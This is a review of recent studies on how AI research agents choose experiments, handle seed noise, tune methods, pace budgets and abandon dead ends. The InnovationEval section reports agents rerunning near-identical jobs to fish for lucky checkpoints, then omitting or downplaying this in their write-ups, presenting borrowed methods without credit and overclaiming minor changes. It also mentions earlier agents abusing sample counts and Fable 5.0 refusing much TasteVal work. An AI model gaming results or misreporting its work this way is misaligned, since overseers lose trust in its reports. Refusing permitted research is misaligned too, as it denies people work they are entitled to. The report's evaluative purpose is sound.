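A much smaller model can also learn the task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on most of a set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. The model picked the winner 77.1% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 61.1% of the time. But leaderboard entries come from different papers, so a method may have won because its authors used more compute or a better base model. Wen and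 colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing ideas only within the same paper.

These studies test whether a model can pick the better of two written ideas, but not whether the winning idea was worth its GPU hours or whether a third idea would have been better than both.

### Judging ideas without measured results

Some tests of research judgment use other people's reactions as the correct answer. *TastyBench* ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gained citations. The papers were about using reinforcement learning to improve language models at reasoning, mathematics and coding. Models read short descriptions of the methods and repeatedly chose the better of two, and *TastyBench* compared the ranking produced by these choices with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, even when told to predict citations.

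This citation test is weak evidence of how well models choose experiments. Citations depend partly on how well known the authors are and how much compute they had. All 38 papers had at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a model recognizes ideas that fail. It also has no human baseline, and people might do just as badly.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can spot a flawed method before anyone uses compute to try it. It contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference, each labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. But the reviewers had read the finished papers, so their scores may partly reflect how well the authors carried out the work. Also, a sound experiment does not always produce a useful result.

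In Anthropic's TASTE, Fable 5 agreed with expert preferences 60% of the time, but reliable expert preferences were hard to obtain. Baig and colleagues had Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety proposals and asked ten researchers to score them. At first, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team kept only the judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident. The estimated 77% agreement for human researchers applies to the final 92 pairs of proposals, where one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. People would probably agree less on the close decisions that make up much of ordinary research.

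Most models scored close to chance, partly because they gave a lot of weight to how well each proposal answered its prompt, a short text about a research problem. The models and the expert researchers had both been instructed not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different prompts. Together with its overall score, this implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Hiding the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

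The researchers' discussions also show why agreeing with experts is different from predicting results. Different predictions, such as how well a technique would generalize, caused 23% of the disagreements. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and ease of success differently, which running the experiment wouldn't settle.

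## Which runs do agents waste, and how do they misread noise?

Agents often waste runs by tuning a method they should replace or by treating lucky results as progress. Tuning the wrong method is most common in older and weaker models, but some of the strongest models still mistake luck for progress. In one test of two agents with 3,000 GPU hours each, both reran nearly identical jobs to get better scores.

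### Sweeps

A sweep is a set of runs that varies one or more settings, such as the learning rate, without changing the method. Most methods need some tuning, but a sweep wastes compute when the method itself limits the score, because even the best settings then raise the score only slightly.

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found that older models such as o1 often struggled to improve much on their first valid solution and typically just ran sweeps over it. The researchers also sorted 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes:

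- **Tuned** submissions follow an existing recipe and change only its settings or make standard choices.
- **Composed** submissions combine published components in a new way but use each one essentially as published.
- **Modified** submissions change the structure of at least one published component.
- **Invented** submissions contain at least one structural component that doesn't exist in the literature.

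Fable 5.0 labelled the submissions and could search the web for earlier work. Most submissions were tuned among attempts with a compute multiplier below 0.5, and most were composed in every group above that. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 from any earlier model. None of the 540 submissions counted as invented. The researchers also found no inventions among about 1,600 experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the top tenth of attempts.

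Of the experts' submissions, 72% were composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified. None were inventions, so these tasks don't show that people invent more than agents do. With 40 GPU hours, combining known techniques may be more likely to succeed than developing a new one. The clearer difference is that experts mostly combined components, while weak attempts mostly ended in tuning.

The labels describe what a Researcher submitted, not how it used its GPU hours. An agent could test ten new combinations, find that none worked, and then submit a tuned standard recipe. So tuning may be partly a result of weak research, not only a cause of it.

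Fulcrum's image-classifier contest shows a similar difference between models. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule. The starting solution trained for 10.5 epochs, and both models cut this to between 9.0 and 9.75 in every attempt. Fable 5, by contrast, introduced new changes to the method.

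### Agents against tuning algorithms

If an agent will mostly tune hyperparameters, a laboratory could use an ordinary tuning algorithm instead. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one H200, divided into five-minute runs, and the researchers repeated the whole test three times.

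The tuning algorithms chose values for 14 settings within fixed ranges. One of them, TPE, estimates which values tend to go with good results. Another, CMA-ES, draws new candidates from a region that it moves and reshapes as results come in. One agent chose values for the same 14 settings, while another could rewrite the training code. The table shows some of the results. The starting code had an error of about 0.991.

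| Method | Average best error | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with help from Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6 editing code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

The agent that only chose settings did worse than random search. It used about 289 runs to get less than a tenth of TPE's improvement. It had settled early on a narrow region, and its average move from one candidate to the next was about a seventh the size of TPE's. It therefore spent most of its 24 hours on runs too similar to provide much new information.

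Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding memory failures mattered more than trying varied settings. But runs that exceeded the memory limit stopped within 30 seconds, so they used little of the budget. LLAMBO, a language-model method, failed in 48% of its runs even though it could see all its earlier failures. It still completed about 258 runs, compared with about 282 for TPE. Lost training time can explain only a little of LLAMBO's worse result, which probably came mostly from poor choices among the settings that did run.

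Qwen3.5-27B did better when it could edit the code, and Opus 4.6, also editing code, did better still. The researchers say that Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE, but the difference was only 0.0002. Results varied by ten times that much between repeats of the same method, so three repeats can't show which is better. TPE has the advantage of not needing a language model, and the main scores leave out the time spent running the language models.

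The best result came from combining CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposed every candidate, and on 30% of runs the language model was given the algorithm's internal state and could change the proposal. In one case, the model switched to a type of attention that needed less memory and rounded the batch sizes to values that suit a GPU. CMA-ES could have found these changes only by trying them. But when Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the runs, the error rose to 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone. So the language model's knowledge of training was useful, but it was poor at keeping track of hundreds of results. This was a single task, and newer models may do better.

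*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports more favourable results. Two agents, using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments on recognizing collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in results, and the settings within each architecture explained 6%. After 50 experiments, the agents reached an average precision of 0.985 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.965 for random search.

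However, Li started counting those 50 experiments after the last of four bug fixes. By then the agents had seen thousands of results, whereas the random search started with none. The 94% figure also doesn't show that the agents avoided sweeps. In each cycle an agent proposed three to five ideas, and a separate program expanded the promising ones into about 25 candidates on average by varying their settings. Architecture could still explain most of the variation because one pretrained video model was far better than the alternatives. The study therefore suggests that changing the method can matter much more than tuning it, but it isn't evidence that the agents divided their compute well between the two.

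### How lucky runs become false gains

In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured seed noise in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a new training method has no effect. The baseline's accuracy averages 50%, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An agent runs the new method several times, changing only the seed or some trivial setting, and reports the best result. If the noise follows a bell curve, the agent will find these false gains:

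| Runs of the new method | Average false gain | Chance of a false gain of at least 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 points | 2% |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 11% |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 21% |
| 50 | 2.2 points | 68% |

The agent reports the best of ten runs, which gives an accuracy of about 51.5% for a method that does nothing. Running the method again with a new seed would give 50% on average. Requiring a gain of two standard deviations works well for a single run, but the best of 50 runs will usually pass that threshold even if the method does nothing.

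The agent could have learned more from the same ten runs by using five on the baseline and five on the new method. The difference between the two averages would then have had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect most real gains of 2 points but not a gain of half a point.

Keeping the best run is reasonable when the goal is a single trained model, since some runs really produce better models and a held-out test can confirm this. But the best run is misleading evidence for a method, because the next person to use the method should expect an average run.

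An agent can guard against mistaking noise for a gain by retesting its best result. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* reruns its best result with several seeds and accepts the gain only if it still exceeds twice the measured noise. The result must also meet a safety constraint on every seed. Estimating the noise takes enough runs too, because an agent that underestimates it will set the threshold too low.

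Neglecting repeats seems to have done Fable 5.1 little harm in TasteVal, where it probably did better than the experts. TasteVal uses tasks designed to have low scoring noise. Changing the seed typically moved a score by only about a fifth as much as the usual change between consecutive experiments. The strongest models also had some of the smallest gaps between the validation and test scores of their official submissions, so they rarely submitted a result that was mostly luck. Neglecting repeats would do more harm on a noisier task, or late in an attempt when the remaining gains are small.

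### Noise can also hide good ideas

An agent that relies on single runs will also reject methods that work. Suppose the new method really adds 1 point, with the same seed noise as before. If the agent runs the baseline and the new method once each, the new method will look worse about 24% of the time. With three runs of each, this falls to about 11%.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes both kinds of mistake in 153 attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after trying one seed, or treated crashes in their own code as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost row normalization, a useful technique, because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds, and used eight only when their estimate of the noise suggested the extra seeds were worth the compute.

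The contest rules also made it hard to benefit from luck. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times on seeds it couldn't change, and the average error had to beat the target by a small margin. A method that only just reached the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect added such rules because models in earlier attempts had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

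The company gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself, and these attempts tended to rank near the top. In 42 attempts, the agent also discovered that repeating a run with the same seed gave a slightly different result, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent could detect smaller differences between two methods by comparing them on the same seed, without using more compute.

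Prime Intellect reports that almost all the models found similar winning ideas and differed mainly in how they ran and interpreted their experiments. This is some evidence that measuring noise helped put these attempts near the top, though a stronger model might both measure noise and have better ideas.

### Bundled runs

Fable 5.1 also tended to bundle several training runs into one TasteVal experiment, while the experts usually made one change per experiment. It proposed about 24 experiments per attempt and cancelled an average of 0.6, mostly because of bugs. The experts proposed about 49 and cancelled 5.4.

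An agent that bundles runs can't learn from one before starting the next. If it bundles four variants of a method, each needing two GPU hours, it commits all eight hours even if the first result would have shown that the method doesn't work.

Bundling runs does no harm when the agent needs all of them, for example to repeat one experiment with several seeds. It also means the agent has fewer descriptions to write. It is unclear how many GPU hours Fable 5.1 lost to bundling. Opus 5.5 proposed about as few experiments as Fable 5.1 and had the best compute multiplier.

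### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can discover a new training method as good as one that human researchers found. The test uses a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which improves a model after its initial training by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes.

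Epoch gave 3,000 GPU hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. This is 75 times the TasteVal budget and would cost $7,500 per agent at TasteVal's price. The agents had no internet access and had to develop a new method that beat a strong existing baseline, which meant thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Epoch then compared their gains with those in the paper.

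On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

When the agents struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training jobs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

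Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, although they say it is unclear how much was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. This differs from Fable 5.1's failure to repeat experiments in TasteVal. Fable 5 understood seed noise well enough to exploit it, so teaching it more statistics might not have helped.

The write-ups were also misleading in other ways. Both described their methods in detail even though the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based on. A laboratory would have to check every result before using it. Checking whether a gain came from lucky runs means training the model again, so a false claim can waste more compute after the agent has finished.

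### When the models knew the answer

By the time Epoch finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch tested two of them, and they showed signs of having memorized the method. Their results therefore indicate how well an agent can carry out an idea it already has.

GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It presented the method without mentioning SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It then claimed as its main innovation a different change that contributed little to its score. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the original result.

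So a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that had worked for its inventors, so its negative results may have come from a faulty implementation, poor settings or seed noise. This resembles how the weaker speedrun models took their own bugs as evidence against an idea. But people can also struggle to reproduce published methods. Testing human experts with the same paper and GPU hours would show how much of the difficulty was specific to the agents.

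### How much weight InnovationEval can bear

InnovationEval covers one research problem and only a few attempts, and a second attempt by the same model might have gone quite differently. Prime Intellect found enough variation between attempts that it started at least three for most models.

The standard was also very high, because Epoch chose a paper that reported a successful method. Many human projects with 3,000 GPU hours would produce nothing as good. No people attempted the task with the same budget, so the result doesn't contradict TasteVal, where the best agents matched or beat experts who were also mostly combining known techniques. The result does show that agents can fail to find a useful new method even with far more compute than they had in TasteVal.

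Restrictions on Fable 5 may have affected its result. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had launched the model with hidden limits on requests about developing frontier language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it decided to make them visible. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

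The limits could have weakened Fable 5's work without an obvious sign if Epoch ran its test while they were hidden. If it ran the test after the change, an older model might have done some of the work. An Anthropic help page describes the restricted tasks as a narrow set and gives distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design and kernel development as examples. A new training method isn't obviously one of these, but Fable 5.0 refused so much of the work in TasteVal that some interference is plausible.

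These limits can't explain why Sol, a model from another company, reached only 15%, or why both agents kept rerunning nearly identical jobs and left most of this out of their write-ups. So the evidence that agents exploited noise is stronger than the evidence that Fable 5 couldn't have found a better method.

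## Do agents abandon dead ends and pace their budgets?

Research agents readily revise the details of a project but rarely reconsider its approach. When researchers gave agents two open research questions and six days for each, the agents settled on an approach early, never started over, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. On tasks with a clear score, agents have also stopped hours early, cancelled training runs they had time to finish, and waited for jobs that had already crashed. Some newer agents use most of their budget, but it isn't clear that a larger budget improves their results.

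### Two opposite errors

An agent can stay with a failing approach too long or drop a promising one on weak evidence. Both errors waste compute, and fixing one can make the other worse. For example, telling an agent to persist would protect good ideas that start badly but also prolong work on bad ones.

Suppose an agent has six candidate approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, and a cheap test that misses a working approach half the time. If the first approach fails the test, its chance of working falls from 20% to about 11%. The agent should try another approach next, because the untested ones still have a 20% chance, but it shouldn't rule the first one out. If all six fail the test and their chances are independent, there is still about a 50% chance that at least one works. Testing the same six more carefully could then be a good use of the remaining budget.

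Premature convergence means committing to one approach before the evidence justifies dropping the others. An agent can recover by backtracking to the choice of approach, which may mean discarding days of work. Fixing a bug, rerunning an experiment or changing a setting is not enough, because it leaves the approach unchanged.

### The shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a test called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the authors' results online or recall them from its training data, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

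The researchers chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper is about whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by adjusting its weights. The goal in the TabPFN paper is an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm must work without access to the correct answers and must not go off when changes in the data are harmless.

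One agent worked on each question, using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, credits for renting GPUs, and 120 hours, which the researchers later extended by 24. The original authors helped set budgets they thought would be sufficient. The agents could delegate work to subagents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

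The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the Personas paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper got a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called its experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

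The projects went wrong when the agents' initial hypotheses ran into problems, not because of engineering. The reviewers found those hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also debugged rented GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without human help.

### How the two agents settled

The researchers had seen premature convergence in trial attempts, so they told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods, but it tested only the first, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours.

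It then gave up its main hypothesis just as quickly. It had hoped to show that traits trained into a model would carry over to behaviour the model hadn't been trained on, but an early test found no effect. Africa thought the agent failed to produce some of these behaviours, which are difficult to produce anyway, largely because its training sets were small and hand-made. The agent could have built a better test, but it repeated the negative result on models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, at about seven GPU hours per random seed. The extra runs made the result more certain but couldn't correct a flaw they all shared.

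The agent didn't compare its method with a rival that had the same training budget until later, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim. An agent that had kept considering the other methods might have run that comparison much earlier.

The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches within its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never looked for a fundamentally different solution. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the alarm the researchers wanted could not exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the argument "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

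However, Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the agent may have been right to drop them. Its mistakes were to conclude that nothing else would work and to spend the rest of the project defending that conclusion.

Both agents continued to backtrack on details, sometimes very well. When a replication seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. But neither agent changed its approach in response to repeated criticism. In 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems that the human reviewers later did. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

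The scaffold allowed agents to start over by giving the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed approaches. They rarely did this, although they often used subagents for other work.

### Underspending and overspending

The Personas agent used just over a third of its $3,000 model budget and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. Both could see how much money was left, and the researchers had encouraged them to use it. One agent nevertheless declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

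Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents are bad at estimating how much they can do in an hour. Models learn mainly from human writing, in which a major revision takes days, but an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

In a laboratory, an agent that is out of ideas should stop even if it has money left, because the savings could pay for another project. These agents had no other project to save for, and both finished with papers that their own reviewers had rejected. But spending more on the same approach probably wouldn't have rescued either paper, so the unspent money seems more like a result of the failure than its cause.

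A rerun of the TabPFN project using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same model budget and time, supports this view. Whenever the agent stopped before exhausting any of its budgets, another copy of the model reviewed the draft, and a program then restarted the agent. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, almost three times as fast as an even pace, and left nearly 100 hours unused.

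The agent tried different hypotheses for most of that time and began to scale up a candidate only when most of the money was gone. It used up the remaining few hundred dollars on a couple of drafts of the paper, which again had underpowered experiments and no new contribution. It did test its ideas on a real dataset that changed over time or between settings, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The restart program and a reasoning mode that ran several agents at once probably contributed to the overspending. Preventing an agent from stopping early is therefore not enough to make it pace its budget.

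### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a tiny sample, but the researchers report that the same failures appeared in all five attempts they observed, counting two earlier trials without extended reasoning and the GPT-5.6 Sol rerun. One unlucky attempt is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. However, the five attempts cover only two questions, both of which called for an original contribution. More incremental research might suit the agents better.

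The grading wasn't blind either. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the questions in their own way and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they published the reviews so that others could judge. The AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with the experts', which offers some independent support. But the agents' own reviewers rejected every draft, so nobody knows whether they would have recognized a good one. A better check would be to have the experts grade the agents' papers mixed in with human papers from similarly short projects.

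The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. The researchers concede that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result. They argue that a human researcher would have changed course while there was still time. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare the agents with a human working to the same deadline.

Faults in the scaffold are another possible explanation. A bug in OpenClaw forced the researchers to reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times. Each reset erased some of the agent's context, which could have made it forget instructions or ideas it had already abandoned. The researchers point out that the two projects failed in similar ways despite the different numbers of resets, and that the rerun in Codex also failed. This is good evidence that the bug wasn't the main cause, but weaker evidence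 against scaffold faults in general, because the team spent less effort adapting Codex to the task.

Six days is also much less than the months the original authors spent. But the agents had to answer only one question from each paper, and they didn't use all their resources. The reviewers mostly objected to the choice of experiments and data, and more time would not necessarily have improved those choices.

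The researchers' own views may also have influenced the study. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators with other views, and the team still disagrees about what went wrong. Some members think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into early beliefs. A fresh start might be enough for an agent locked into early beliefs, but one that lacks creativity needs new ideas.

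Opus 4.8 is also no longer among the best models for choosing experiments. The team plans to repeat the test with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Different names for the same idea

Agents also converge too early on tasks with a clear score. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent three times on each of ResearchGym's five tasks, limiting each attempt to 12 hours and $10 of model use. The agent beat the strongest baseline in only 1 of the 15 attempts.

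In the successful attempt, the agent had to explain which parts of a time series had led to a model's prediction. It kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating work. Its method beat the original paper's on one of the two main measures but fell below the baseline on the other. Given 24 hours and $20, the commercial coding agents Claude Code (with Opus 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2-Codex) struggled with the same problems.

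From the transcripts, Garikaparthi and colleagues identified seven recurring failures:

- The agent commits to a method without basic checks, such as reproducing the baseline.
- It tunes settings when the results call for a larger change.
- It changes several things at once, or changes the evaluation, so it can't tell what helped.
- It keeps patching the first approach that runs and ignores the alternatives.
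- It starts expensive runs before checking its code, or leaves no time for the final evaluation.
- It loses track of experiments that run in parallel.
- Its context window fills up, and it forgets important details or makes more mistakes.

The agent often gave old ideas new names. One task was continual learning, in which a model must learn new things without forgetting what it learned before. The task description left the method open, but the researchers examined more than 20 attempts and found that all of them trained a small set of added weights and penalized changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

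The agent started fresh in each of these attempts and kept arriving at the same recipe. This suggests that restarting a project would help less than it might seem to. A new agent might propose failed ideas again unless it knew they had failed.

In one attempt per task, the agent received a short description of the original paper's method, but none of these attempts beat the baseline. On a reinforcement-learning task, the method depended on generated training data, but the agent's generator never produced any. The agent still predicted that the results "should improve substantially". Its final score was 71, compared with about 4,100 for the original method.

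An agent in this position can keep training a broken system, as this one did, or it can mistake its own bug for a flaw in the idea, which may be why Fable 5.1 gave up a sound method in InnovationEval. Before deciding whether to continue, it needs to find out whether its code works well enough to test the idea.

Every agent in Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues' *PostTrainBench* (2026) also relied mainly on one method, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Each agent had ten hours on one H100 to train a base model, which has learned only to continue text, to do well on a chosen test. Some wrote as many as ten versions of their training script, mostly changing the data and settings. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and always after supervised fine-tuning.

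This is weaker evidence of premature convergence, because supervised fine-tuning is a sensible first choice when time is short. But the best agent averaged only 23.2%, while the versions fine-tuned by the base models' developers averaged 51.1%. Rank and colleagues expect closing the gap to require other methods.

### Cancelling good runs and waiting for dead ones

Agents make the same errors within a single run. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu et al., 2026) tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on 20 tasks in language-model research. In one attempt, a training run needed about ten hours and the agent had 21 left. The agent decided that progress was too slow, cancelled the training run and looked for a simpler approach, which led to a worse result. Had it waited, it would still have had about 11 hours to try something else.

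In another attempt, an agent started a job on one GPU and forgot about it. Fifty-five steps later, it launched a training run that needed every GPU on the same machine, and the run failed because there wasn't enough memory. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model's declining memory and attention over a long task.

In one PostTrainBench example, Opus 4.5 was too patient with a slow training run. It had ten hours to improve a model's programming and began by training the model on about 203,000 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the run was 38% complete and had an estimated nine hours to go. It then timed out. At that speed, the whole run would have taken nearly 15 hours, which the agent could have worked out after a few minutes of training.

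The agent recovered by cutting the data to 20,000 examples. With only 48 minutes left, it began one more run, which produced its final model and raised the score from 28.7% to 37.3%. Opus 4.5 regularly checked how much time remained, so it probably knew the deadline, but it didn't compare the deadline with the length of the run soon enough.

ResearchGym reports a similar pair of cases. In one, a GPT-5 agent started three training jobs in parallel, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. In the other, Claude Code was monitoring a training job that had crashed. The job's log had stopped changing at 12:57 p.m., and the agent checked it six times between 8:46 and 10:13 p.m. It noticed that the log was stuck but decided that the output might be delayed.

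Both agents guessed what a lack of log output meant instead of investigating. The first didn't wait long enough and the second waited too long, so making agents more or less patient in general wouldn't fix both errors. A short test job that should write to its log within a minute could have shown whether the lack of output was normal. An explicit stopping criterion could also have ended the second job hours earlier.

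### When stopping early costs performance

Many PostTrainBench agents stopped long before their ten-hour limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before ten hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites a note on the benchmark's public leaderboard that GPT-5.5 had to be prompted to continue each time it stopped early.

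Among agents that used the same scaffold, longer attempts tended to score higher. Better models may both work longer and make better use of each hour, so this doesn't show that persistence caused the higher scores. Comparisons that hold the model fixed gave mixed results. When Rank and colleagues raised GPT-5.3 Codex's reasoning setting from medium to high, its average time rose from 53 to 99 minutes and its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%. The same change made GPT-5.1 Codex Max work for about five and a half hours instead of four, but its score fell from 19.7% to 17.2%.

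Changing the time limit is a more direct test. After one hour, agents averaged about 10% to 12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit, while Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours. To decide whether to continue, an agent therefore has to check whether its recent experiments are still producing gains and whether it has any different ideas left to try, not just how much time has passed.

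ResearchGym's agent, which ran on GPT-5, levelled off after about nine hours. The researchers then resumed its best attempt on each task and gave it another 12 hours and $10. The results didn't improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. GPT-5 is an older model than Fable 5, which kept improving its results for more than a week in the NanoGPT speedrun.

### Do results improve with a larger budget?

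*RSIGym* (2026) tests this with newer agents. Each agent tries to improve a language model with 35 billion parameters by changing its training data, its training settings and the scaffold it runs in. The agent pays for this work from a single budget that it can check, but its own tokens don't count toward that budget. If the money runs out, the environment stops even a training run in progress.

Six agents each made one attempt on each of five benchmarks, with a budget of $500 per attempt. In the table, the score shows how much of the gap between the starting result and a perfect result the agent closed, on average. Spending and time are totals for all five attempts.

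| Agent | Score | Spending (of $2,500) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.481 | $1,910 | 44.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | $2,084 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.434 | $1,096 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.409 | $1,343 | 19.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.332 | $862 | 17.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.208 | $162 | 16.0 |

The paper concludes that spending doesn't explain the ranking. This is clearly true among the top four agents, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent less than GPT-6 Astra and did better. But across all six, agents that spent more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and the two that spent least came last. Six agents are too few to settle the question, and a better model might both spend more and achieve more per dollar.

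The OpenAI agents chose to stop early. Excluding the final evaluation, each worked for a total of 9 to 12 hours across the five benchmarks, while the two Claude agents worked for 24 to 37 hours. GPT-6 Sol submitted its work on two of the benchmarks without completing any test of its performance. This saved a lot of money, but the agent had no evidence that further work was unnecessary.

Comparing the same agent at different budgets is a better way to measure the budget's effect. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each attempted two benchmarks, one about fixing software and one about working in a computer terminal, with budgets of $500 and $1,000. With the larger budget, GPT-6 Astra improved slightly on both, with 7 more successes in 300 tries on the software benchmark and 5 more in 267 on the terminal benchmark. Opus 5 improved on the software benchmark but had 16 fewer successes in 267 tries on the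 terminal benchmark.

With one attempt at each budget, differences of this size could easily be luck. No agent used up the larger budget, so the comparison measures the effect of offering more money rather than spending it. On the terminal benchmark, Opus 5 spent $440 of the $500 and $869 of the $1,000, close to 87% each time. It may have paced itself by the size of the budget, not by what the work needed, though one pair of attempts can't confirm this.

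How the agents spent the money may have mattered more. In eight of ten comparisons within these attempts, more training led to a lower score. Several agents noticed this and switched to lighter training. On the software benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first trained model wrote malformed commands. The agent persisted with training and later produced a model that followed the command format more reliably. This raised the success rate in development tests from 34% to 60% and led to the best final result on that benchmark.

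Opus 5 took longer to find the fault in a separate attempt, in which it could change only the training data and had no internet access. It increased the number of training examples from 45 to 1,691, but the score of the model it was training stayed between 3% and 6% on the terminal benchmark. Opus 5 eventually found that its data format was teaching the model to stop reasoning, and the score rose to 10% after it corrected the format. The submitted model still scored 7.9% in the final evaluation, below the starting model's 10.5%. The attempt took nearly 12 hours and cost $469. Testing the format on a small dataset first might have saved much of that money.

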